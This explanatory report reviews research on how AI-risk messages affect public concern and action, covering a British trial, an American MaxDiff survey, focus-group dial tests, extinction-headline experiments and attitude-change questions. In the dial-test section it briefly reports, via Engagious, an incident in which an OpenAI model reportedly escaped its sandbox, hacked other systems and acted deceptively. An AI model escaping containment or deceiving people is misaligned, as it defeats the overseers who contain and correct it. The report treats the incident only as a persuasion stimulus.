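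Both accounts date from around March 2026 and probably describe the same study, though neither names it. The lab's proposal listed AI warfare among the harms to test, and an experiment inside a representative poll could easily include questions about concern as well as action. If it was the same study, the network's "therefore" is wrong, because the harm that worried people most was not the one that made them most willing to act. Weapons may still have ranked second for willingness to act, since the published scores cover only four harms.

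One explanation is that willingness to act may depend more on how much a text raises people's concern than on how concerned they end up. Suppose people rate autonomous weapons 8 out of 10 as a threat before reading about them and 8.2 afterwards. Weapons can still top the threat ranking, even though the text barely changed anyone's view. If a text about the environment moves people from 5 to 6.5, the environment still ranks lower as a threat, but the text has given its readers more new reason to act.

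People also need a way to act. The lab notes on ZNetwork that every data centre needs a planning application, a water permit and elected officials willing to approve it. In Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, residents and climate activists fought a data centre that Meta proposed in 2021. They petitioned the council and occupied its public hall, but lost the vote that December. Local elections then gave an anti-data-centre party a majority, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of land that Meta needed, and the company had dropped the project by July 2022. People alarmed by autonomous weapons have no town council to lobby, and may doubt that a defence ministry would listen.

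The February march in London partly fits this explanation. That week, the news was full of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, after which OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the supplier of AI for the American military's classified systems. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to bring it up, but the marchers they asked had not been following it. Still, some people do act on the issue. Pull the Plug, one of the groups behind the march, put up posters at OpenAI's London office to protest against the company's role in AI-powered warfare.

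Campaigns against data centres have produced action on a large scale. Residents of Seattle sent more than 96,000 emails to the city council before it adopted a moratorium, according to ZNetwork. This is encouraging for the environmental framing, but it doesn't replicate the trial. People who oppose a data centre near their home may object to the noise or lack of consultation and care much less about AI's effect on the environment in general. The lab's article also goes straight from a Gallup poll of Americans to the trial without mentioning that the trial's participants were British.

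The experiment by Brodeur and co-authors gives separate evidence that environmental messages can change opinions about AI. Negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. But the experiment compared environmental messages with each other, so it can't show that they work better than messages about jobs or extinction. It also measured opinions rather than actions.

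Some of the people promoting the result have an interest in it. The July article urges foundations to pay for campaigns against data centres and cites the Climate Emergency Fund as an example because it has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. Manifund lists the fund among Social Change Lab's recent donors. These ties are not evidence that the lab favoured the environment, but preregistration can't ensure that it wrote all 11 arguments equally well, which is another reason to want the texts and the raw averages.

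### Anger

According to the lab's article, anger was the emotion "most strongly associated" with action. In the second-hand version, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Either could be right, so fear might have a weaker link with action than anger does, or no link.

In both versions, the link between anger and willingness to act is a correlation. The lab randomly assigned people to read about surveillance or job loss, so it could test whether one text made people angrier than another. Because it couldn't randomly assign anger itself, the study doesn't show that anger made people more willing to act.

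The correlation could arise even if anger doesn't make people more willing to act. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people read a text and 200 of them are habitual campaigners. Half of the campaigners and a fifth of the others are willing to act, whether or not the text angers them. The text angers 160 of the 200 campaigners and 240 of the other 800 people.

- Angry readers: 80 campaigners and 48 others are willing to act, which is 128 out of 400, or 32%.
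- Readers who are not angry: 20 campaigners and 112 others are willing, which is 132 out of 600, or 22%.

Here, anger predicts a difference of 10 percentage points in willingness to act but doesn't cause any of it, so a group that rewrote its leaflets to enrage people would gain nothing. The lab could reduce this problem by asking about past activism before people read the text and adjusting for the answers, but it could not adjust for differences it hadn't measured.

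Anger could still plausibly lead people to act. It usually has a target, such as a company that hid its plans from a town, while frightened people may prefer not to think about the threat. Studies of climate activism have also linked anger to action fairly consistently, and fear less so, though much of that evidence has the same weakness.

A causal test would have to randomly assign people to feel different emotions. Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions and Policy Views*, used videos to induce positive or negative emotions in two online experiments across the United States. Negative emotions increased support for protectionism and restrictive immigration policies. These results concern policy views, so they don't show whether emotion would also make people sign petitions or march.

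For AI, researchers could write two versions of a text with the same facts, except that one also names a company that knew about the damage and concealed it. They would check that this version raised anger and left fear about the same, then offer everyone the petition. This would not isolate anger perfectly, because naming a culprit also gives readers someone to pressure. A video that angers people about something unrelated to AI would avoid that problem, but it would be less like anything a campaign would use.

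### Nearness and concern for others

Participants in the trial were reportedly also more willing to act when they felt the harm was happening now, and when they were concerned for other people, especially those they felt responsible for. There is no sign that the lab randomised either factor. It may have linked immediacy to willingness by asking participants how soon they expected each harm, or by noticing that the higher-ranked harms were more immediate.

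If the lab compared the harms with each other, it had only 11 cases, and they differ in much more than timing. Water use by data centres is a present problem and extinction a future one, but water use is also easier to picture and believe. Relationship harms fit the theory poorly. They scored only 38, well below job losses, even though chatbot companions are already in wide use and people still expect many of the job losses to come later.

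If the lab asked participants for their own estimates, the problem is the same as with anger. People who think a harm is close may already follow the news about AI, or may say it is close because they have decided to act.

A factorial trial could easily randomise both factors, using four versions of one text about extinction. Each version would date the danger to either the next five years or the next fifty, and describe the victims as either the reader's own children or people in general. If the version with the near date and the reader's children made people much more willing to act, campaigners who care about extinction could keep their subject and change how they present it. If all four versions did equally badly, the more likely problem would be the subject of extinction itself, or readers not believing in the danger.

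## Which AI risk messages do people choose as most compelling?

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 adults in the United States a set of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. They asked people to choose between messages, whereas the British trial asked participants how willing they were to act after reading about an AI harm. Jobs scored highest, children second and existential risk last.

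The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to press for AI regulation, and they argue that campaigners should start with harms people can picture in their own lives, because warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement. They present the survey as validating that argument.

They recruited people through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They kept the messages similar in length but varied the tactic. Some stated a risk, some appealed to what most people think, and some told a very short story. One story on the mental health theme read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

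### How MaxDiff turns choices into scores

The survey used *MaxDiff* (maximum difference scaling), in which each question shows a few messages and people pick the best and the worst. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing 4 of the 18 messages at random, so they saw each message about 3.3 times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times.

The simplest score for a message is

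score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

If people picked a message as best in 35% of its appearances and as worst in 15%, its score would be 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20. Scores can range from −1 to 1. The scores of all 18 messages must average about zero because people choose exactly one best and one worst message in every question.

MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, which stops them from giving most messages high marks, as they tend to when rating them one at a time. It also gets a lot of information from each person. Picking the best and worst of four messages settles five of the six possible pairs and leaves only the order of the middle two unknown, so fifteen questions give 75 comparisons per person.

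A petition trial with the same 1,063 people would have been too small to compare the messages reliably. With 18 messages and a control group, each arm would have had about 56 people, and at a signing rate of about 25%, the trial could have detected only gaps of about 23 percentage points or more. In the MaxDiff survey, chance would typically shift a message's score by only 0.01 or 0.02.

The simple score has a flaw, which is that it ignores the competition. A mediocre message looks good if it happens to appear beside three bad ones. Analysts often correct for this with a choice model that gives each message i a strength uᵢ. When a question shows a set S of messages, the model's probability that someone picks i as best is

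P(i is best) = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ), summing over every message j in S

For the worst pick, the model reverses the signs of the strengths and leaves out the message already picked as best. A computer then finds the strengths that make people's actual choices most probable.

For example, a message with strength 0 has a 48% chance of being chosen as the best of four if the other three all have strength −1, but only an 11% chance if they all have strength 1. Its simple score would be very different in these two cases, although its strength in the model is the same. Each message appears 3,540 times in random sets, so the effects of stronger and weaker competitors nearly cancel out, and the two methods should give almost the same ranking. The model matters more for small groups, and most of all for individuals, who see each message only three or four times.

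Trippenbach and colleagues don't give a formula, but they say people picked messages averaging zero as best about as often as worst, which fits the simple score.

### How much one message can matter

Mental health finished in the bottom half of the themes, largely because of the therapy message. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the other two mental health messages average zero, so the therapy message scored three times as far below zero as the theme as a whole. Without it, mental health would have ranked above inequality and existential risk, both of which people picked as worst more often than as best.

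Testing three texts per theme is better than testing one per harm, as the British trial probably did, but one odd sentence can apparently still move a theme by a place or more. That makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that the theme matters more than the tactic. If each theme had one message per tactic, the therapy message was the only story about mental health. Its failure could be due to the storytelling, the combination of a story with that subject, or that particular sentence. Perhaps readers found it implausible that a chatbot would make someone doubt reality.

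The result for children looks more reliable. Scores varied least among the three messages about children, so the theme's high rank doesn't depend on one unusually high-scoring message. The paper also reports that jobs and children outperformed the other themes whichever tactic the messages used.

The paper's summary calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the detailed results are more mixed. It was worst or second worst for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, while Trump voters and the oldest participants liked the messages about weapons more than others did. People over 65 were the keenest on the messages about children and jobs, although the jobs result is a little surprising because most of them have retired.

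These subgroup results are less reliable than the overall ranking. If the sample matched the adult population, it included only about 120 people aged 18 to 24. The authors also compared six themes across many groups, so some surprising rankings would turn up by chance.

### A ranking without a control group

A MaxDiff survey has no control group, and its choice model estimates only how strong the messages are relative to each other. Adding the same amount c to every message's strength multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by exp(c), so no probability changes. People would therefore make the same choices whether all 18 messages were excellent or useless, as long as the differences in strength between them stayed the same.

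Even if people could perfectly judge how each message affects them, we couldn't tell from their choice of the most compelling one whether the others encourage or discourage action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading about jobs raises petition signing by 8 percentage points and reading about extinction raises it by 4. A campaigner could use either message. If the effects were instead 1 point and −3 points, the extinction message would put people off signing, but people would still rank jobs first.

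To deal with this, some researchers ask after each choice whether all, some or none of the four messages would get the person to act. This gives the scale something like a zero, although it still depends on what people say they would do.

Separate evidence suggests that low-ranked messages can still have an effect. In three preregistered experiments described by Neuroscience News, 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, says the catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe, but argues that campaigners should begin with something else. These claims are compatible because a message can have an effect and still be less effective than another.

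Average scores can also hide messages that a few people find very compelling. Suppose one person in ten picks an extinction message as best every time it appears, and four in ten pick it as worst every time. It scores 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30, which would probably put it near the bottom. A blander message that people pick as best 20% of the time and as worst 10% of the time scores 0.10. The blander message is more likely to help win a referendum. But a campaign organising a march needs only a small share of the public, and the one in ten who always pick the extinction message may be the people it needs.

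Trippenbach and colleagues are a little unclear about what people were choosing. They introduce the survey as a way to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But when describing the method, they say people picked the messages they found most and least compelling, and in the results they call the weakest messages the "least persuasive".

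A person could easily give different answers to these questions. Someone might find a message about children compelling, meaning true and upsetting, and think the right response is to take away their own child's phone. The paper's claim that jobs and children have the "highest potential to mobilize people" depends on the wording about action. Even with that wording, people are predicting their own behaviour, and they can't answer that none of the four messages would get them to act.

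In Blumenau and Lauderdale's work on British political arguments, the arguments that people judged stronger also changed other people's stated views more. So a high MaxDiff score is probably a fair sign that a message persuades. It is weaker evidence that the message moves people to act, which that work did not test.

A campaign with 18 draft messages, for example, could sensibly use MaxDiff to choose three or four and then test those in a randomised trial. It should also include at least one low-ranked message in the trial, because otherwise it can't find out whether the MaxDiff stage eliminated an effective message.

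### Why might extinction have come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail.

People avoid thinking about their own death. According to *terror management theory*, reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview, so they play down or reject the message that reminded them. The paper suggests that a slogan as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention and then trigger this defence.

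People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year, and most people guess far too low, even those who have been to university. Many scenarios of AI catastrophe involve AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. According to the paper, such scenarios feel unrealistic to people who expect steady progress.

The last reason is that people can't relate extinction to anything in their own lives. The paper cites the *self-reference effect*, in which people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Parents can imagine losing a child to a harmful relationship with a chatbot, but nobody has experience of a superintelligent machine.

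The survey tested none of these explanations. It didn't measure fear of death, understanding of growth or memory for the messages, and the authors describe their use of the theories as inferential. The self-reference effect is a finding about memory, so applying it to political engagement requires a further inference.

Some of the survey's results fit the theories badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and beat messages about inequality, which doesn't threaten anyone's life. They should have done very badly if reminders of death put people off. Messages about children also did well, although participants in the researchers' focus groups repeatedly connected the theme with Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots.

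The paper offers a partial answer. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved opinion even though it was full of death, and the paper attributes this to many viewers knowing about Hiroshima or remembering bombed cities from the Second World War. That may be right, but if so, the film's effect came mostly from familiarity and little from fear of death.

A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will cause human extinction. The paper cites surveys in which both the public and experts consider catastrophe unlikely. Thinking a warning is false is enough to explain why people don't find it compelling, without any special defence mechanism. Exponential growth bias could cause this disbelief, but so could the lack of evidence in a one-sentence message, or distrust of whoever gives the warning.

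Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If people are shutting out thoughts of death, a message could put more emphasis on how to prevent it. If they can't relate to the danger, the message could describe what would happen to one family. If they don't believe the danger is real, the message needs better evidence. A trial could compare these three versions of the same warning.

Campaigners are already changing the untested account as they pass it on. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* attributes three barriers to Trippenbach and colleagues, but only the first two match theirs. It replaces the third, a lack of personal experience, with the interesting but different hypothesis that a story needs a victim to rescue and extinction leaves no survivor to root for.

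### Comparing the American and British rankings

Jobs ranked first in the American survey but scored well behind the environment in Social Change Lab's trial. Much of this difference comes from what was on each list.

| AI harm | American MaxDiff survey | British index of willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | not included | 100 |
| Jobs | first of six themes | 58 |
| Children | second | no published score |
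| Relationships | no separate theme | 38 |
| Extinction | last | 14 |

Only jobs and extinction have a clear result in both columns, and jobs beat extinction in both. That agreement is stronger evidence because the two studies used different countries, texts and methods. The studies can't contradict each other about whether the environment beats jobs, because the Americans weren't offered the environment as a choice. They also can't settle how children compare with the environment, which would be useful for campaigners to know.

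The Seismic Foundation's message survey had no environmental theme, though the foundation's earlier research gave some reason to include one. In June 2025, four months before the message survey, it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and sorted them into 20 groups with similar attitudes. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these groups to campaigners as especially likely to take civic action. One of the two, the "World Guardians", worries about climate change more than average and expects AI to make it worse.

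Another American list also left out the energy and water that data centres use. Clearer Thinking ran a study with 403 people in the same month, and its 16 concerns about AI included even the suffering of AI systems. Clearer Thinking says the energy and water issue became more prominent in debate while the study was under way, so a ranking made in October 2025 may have come too early to include it.

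People may also find a message about jobs compelling without acting on it. In their focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. People who think this way might well choose a jobs message in a MaxDiff survey and then not sign anything. This would also help explain why jobs messages did less well in Britain, where the outcome was willingness to act.

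This explanation rests on remarks in focus groups, and the British participants may have seen things differently. To test it, researchers could randomly split one sample in half and show both halves the same texts, then give one half a MaxDiff task and the other a petition. If the jobs message ranked first in the MaxDiff task but did not draw the most signatures, the message people chose as most compelling would not be the one that most moved them to act.

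### Dial tests and a real incident

In a *dial test*, people listen to a script or watch a film and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Researchers average the dial positions from moment to moment to see how the audience responded to each sentence. A discussion usually follows. Engagious, an American message-testing firm, moved its dial tests online in 2020, which lets it put people from different regions in the same focus group.

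In July and August 2026, Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests on AI risk with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a four-step narrative that starts with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to emerging problems, future catastrophe and finally specific regulations. In this narrative, the message about jobs prepares listeners for the one about extinction, whereas a MaxDiff survey makes people choose between them.

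In the July round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as grounds for concern about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the August round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. According to Engagious, an OpenAI model escaped from its "sandbox", a closed test environment, then hacked others and acted deceptively.

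Engagious replaced the company leaders' warnings with an account of this incident and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

This fits the idea that disbelief was the obstacle. Conservatives who distrust technology executives might also pay more attention to an event than to those executives' opinions. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed something similar in Google data, where worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the Center for AI Safety's statement and the British government's AI summit, then rose in August 2025 with the news of Adam Raine's death. Heavy press coverage could have caused that rise whatever campaigners said, so it is weak evidence at most.

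However, the July and August participants were not randomly assigned to hear about the company leaders or Hugging Face, so the August group may have been more open to the whole subject. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The new version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which might by itself have made sceptics more receptive. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which users of AI didn't think applied to them, with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing". If listeners stopped trusting the July script at the word "dumber", they would have found its later warnings less convincing too.

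Focus groups are also small. If each round had 20 conservatives, and their dial scores had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale (both numbers are guesses), the comparison would have had 80% power only for differences of at least about 18 points, even with random assignment. People also influence each other in the discussions, so one articulate sceptic in July could have made a whole group more negative.

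Dial tests are better at finding faults in a script. A MaxDiff survey would have shown that a message about AI making people dumber did badly, but people in the groups explained why. Conservatives in the groups were also more willing to accept particular rules, such as a duty to report incidents, than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that regulation would work at all, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. A survey can then measure how common such views are. Diffusion.Au's report *UK AI Compass* combined focus groups and real-time testing of five policy messages with a survey of 2,774 adults.

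In the July round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The Hugging Face story may therefore have made people more frightened without adding much to their existing support for regulation. It might still make them care enough to act, but the dial tests didn't measure that.

Engagious could test the story properly by randomly giving half of a new sample the leaders' warnings and the other half the incident, while keeping the rest of the script the same. Offering everyone a petition at the end would show whether the story also gets people to act.

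## What do warnings of human extinction do to opinion?

Extinction came last in both the British and the American rankings, but neither ranking shows whether a warning of extinction changes people's views. The largest experiments on that question were designed for a slightly different purpose, to test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI is already doing.

### The distraction hypothesis

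Many critics of extinction warnings think they distract people from the harms AI causes today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, and that the main concern should be the suffering that can be caused by technologies that exist now or soon will.

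These arguments often come with the *distraction hypothesis*, an empirical claim that people have limited attention and so will worry less about biased decisions, misinformation or lost jobs the more they hear about extinction. Some critics add that this benefits technology companies because their current products then get less scrutiny.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this hypothesis in the three preregistered headline experiments mentioned earlier, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with the opening lines of the article. A second read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read no headlines, so the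 treatment effects include any effect of reading about AI at all.

The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the arms would differ in content but not in tone.

The first experiment ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. All the participants were members of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

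In February, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this "capability" question might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. So in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they used all three measures.

### What the headlines changed

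The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted P values account for the 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
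| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, raising readers' ratings by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale. That is the same as 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point while the rest did not change. The effect is modest, but it came from a few sentences, and a similar effect appeared in a new sample four months later.

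Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive. The exception is the May result for impact, which just misses significance and is the best evidence for distraction in the set. One might expect distraction here, because a biased hiring decision could easily seem less serious straight after a paragraph about human extinction.

The June experiment didn't reproduce the fall found in May. Calculated from the published P value, the June effect on impact probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. Warnings of extinction could still make present harms seem slightly less serious by contrast, but a large effect is unlikely.

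*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, claiming the results show that warnings of extinction clearly increase concern about present harms. The February experiment supports that, but the later ones don't, since none of their increases remained significant after correction. A comment under the post makes the better point that stories about present harms might still distract people from extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had an arm that could test this, but their article reports effects only for the extinction headlines.

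### Concern, attention and policy

According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. The three main measures don't quite show this, because none of them measured how worried people were, and people can worry about a disaster they think is unlikely. In June, participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than present harm and thought existential harm was less likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

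The ratings also let people raise one concern without lowering another, but outside the experiments attention is limited. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to move another story inside, and a minister who spends a week on a summit about catastrophic risk has a week less for hiring algorithms. The experiments gave people extra headlines without taking anything away, so they couldn't detect this kind of distraction.

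Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had found the distraction argument convincing, similarly distinguished individual opinions from the coalitions that lobby over policy. In remarks quoted in the LessWrong post, he says he was wrong about distraction and changed his mind more than a year before the experiments came out. He doesn't think the fear about policy has come true either. In his view, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms have often benefited from each other's work, starting with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

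*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches much the same verdict. It splits the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms into two steps: the warnings make politicians focus on the future, and that focus draws them away from present harms. The paper finds that attention to immediate problems has not fallen and has sometimes grown. But interest in everything about AI has grown since ChatGPT appeared, so present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as unresolved, since there is no control group of governments that never heard the warning.

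Hoes and Gilardi's results remove one reason for campaigners to avoid warning of extinction, since such a warning is unlikely to do much damage to public concern about other harms, but they give little reason to use one. The study also measured support for a petition for responsible AI development and willingness to sign one, but the article's text gives no results for either, so its findings are about what people believe.

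### Articles on benefits and risks

An American experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 gives some evidence on whether a darker view of AI carries over into opinions about what society should do. In May 2024, about 3,000 people read either a one-sentence definition of AI or the definition followed by one of two mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article described AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education. The other described risks in the same areas, such as medical errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write.

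The effects below are differences from the control group, in points on seven-point scales. In the table, "none" means there was no clear effect.

| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will have positive effects | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | none | +0.21 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | none | −0.22 |
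| Belief that scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | none | +0.31 |

The article on risks had a stronger effect on every outcome. It turned people against AI's development much more than it turned them towards regulation, which is less welcome to campaigners because most of them want a law. Perhaps most people already thought regulation was important, so their support couldn't rise much. Campaigners may also dislike the fall in trust in science, since they often rely on scientists to deliver their warnings.

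There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers report the same two effects, +0.24 and −0.67, for support for development and for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. They also ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which could not apply to the control group. The control group finished with 1,330 people and the article arms with 829 and 877. If the arms started at equal size, this rule removed about a third of the people in each article arm, and those who stayed may have been more interested in AI or more open to persuasion.

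The article on risks was mainly about everyday harms, so it can't show what a warning of extinction adds. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older American experiment, tested a one-sentence negative message that mentioned many dangers and ended with the possibility that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message and 59% of those who read a hopeful one. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference. The three-point difference between the negative message and no message is small, and the other dangers mentioned may account for some of it.

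### A talk at Harvard

Studies without a control group have reported much larger shifts in opinion. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The audience answered the same survey before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. The median estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

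The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which counts as a rise of 20 points. In principle, one person moving between those ranges could cause that rise. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

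Even the smaller rise is hard to interpret. The Harvard study had no control group, so any change in people's answers that came merely from thinking about the question again counted as an effect of the talk.

People may also have given the answer they thought Soares wanted. They had just spent an hour in a room with him, and he believes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, before answering the same question again. The survey's anonymity helps, but a control group wouldn't remove this pressure, because only people who heard the talk would feel it. Asking again a month later, in a survey with no visible connection to Soares, would be a better check.

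The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the talk had annoyed them, the average change among the rest would overstate the talk's effect.

Some of the change was probably real. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, whereas none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them. Genuine persuasion would produce this pattern, because newcomers had more to learn, but newcomers may also be more inclined to defer to a confident speaker.

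### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, used an even weaker method. He recruited 100 Americans, 80 through Prolific and 20 from friends and family, and randomly gave each person one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. The survey took about three minutes. Afterwards, 79% reported being more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% more supportive of federal regulation. He concluded that public opinion on AI risk is highly tractable.

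Wilson's pilot did not measure concern before people read the text, though it is often grouped with before-and-after studies. He asked people afterwards whether the text had affected their concern, and offered five answers: less concerned, no change, and slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Three of the five answers are increases, so people picking at random would report an increase 60% of the time. People could also guess from the list which answer he expected.

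A deeper problem with such questions is that people often answer a different one. During Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a pollster asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021) argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* that most of these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. Similarly, someone who has feared AI for years may choose "much more concerned" to express that fear, even if the text did not increase it.

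Graham and Coppock checked people's reports of how information had changed their views against randomised experiments on the same information. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* confirms that the reports got the direction of the change wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons. The researchers recommend asking people for their present opinion, and then what it would have been if they hadn't known the information. This method got the direction wrong in only 3 of 20.

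Question wording can change the result a great deal. In SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of people reported more concern about COVID because of a new variant when asked about change, compared with 17% when given the two-part question. Wilson's 79% could be inflated by more or less than this, and the pilot doesn't show by how much.

The comparison between Wilson's four texts is still fair, because readers were assigned to them at random and all got the same flawed question. A story about people gradually losing control to AI did best, averaging 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3. An explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally did worst, averaging 1.24. With about 25 readers per text, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so the story's lead is mainly a reason to test it on more people.

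### Why some people reject the extinction statement

The Harvard audience also considered the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% agreed with it. In a 2023 survey of the American public by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

To find out why, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 more Americans to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 who disagreed, some of which fitted several themes. The most common theme, in 36% of the comments, was that other problems matter more. Other themes were that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%) and that it was not a threat yet (21.6%). The view that the danger was science fiction appeared in only 2.9%.

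The statement's wording may partly explain the emphasis on other problems. It names pandemics and nuclear war, and many people ranked AI against them. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Someone who thinks AI is fairly dangerous and would support regulating it can therefore end up opposing a statement about its dangers because they think a nuclear war would be worse. The comparison might be especially unhelpful with young people. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of respondents younger than the median age cited other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older respondents.

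Rethink Priorities avoids claiming that the comparison backfires. People may reject it and still be as worried about AI as they would have been without it. They may also not know why they disagreed, and have given the first respectable reason that came to mind. About 31% of the sample disagreed, and only about 11% of the sample disagreed and cited other priorities. Even if the comparison put off everyone in that 11%, it could still be worth making if it showed enough other people how serious the danger is said to be.

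The comments suggest that a campaigner could drop the comparison for people who resent it, or warn of severe harm instead of extinction for people who find extinction hard to believe. For those who think the danger is far off, Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparations have to start early. That objection may have weakened since 2023, when one person wrote that Siri couldn't reliably take down their text messages.

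A trial could test the comparison by showing one group the full statement, a second group a version that ends after "global priority", and a control group neither. All three groups would then need to answer the same question, such as whether they support a particular law. Counting how many people agree with each version wouldn't be enough, because the shorter one makes a smaller claim and is easier to accept. If the full statement left people less supportive of the law than the control group, the comparison would be a likely cause, and the shorter version's result would show whether removing it helped.

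## Does the way a risk is told matter?

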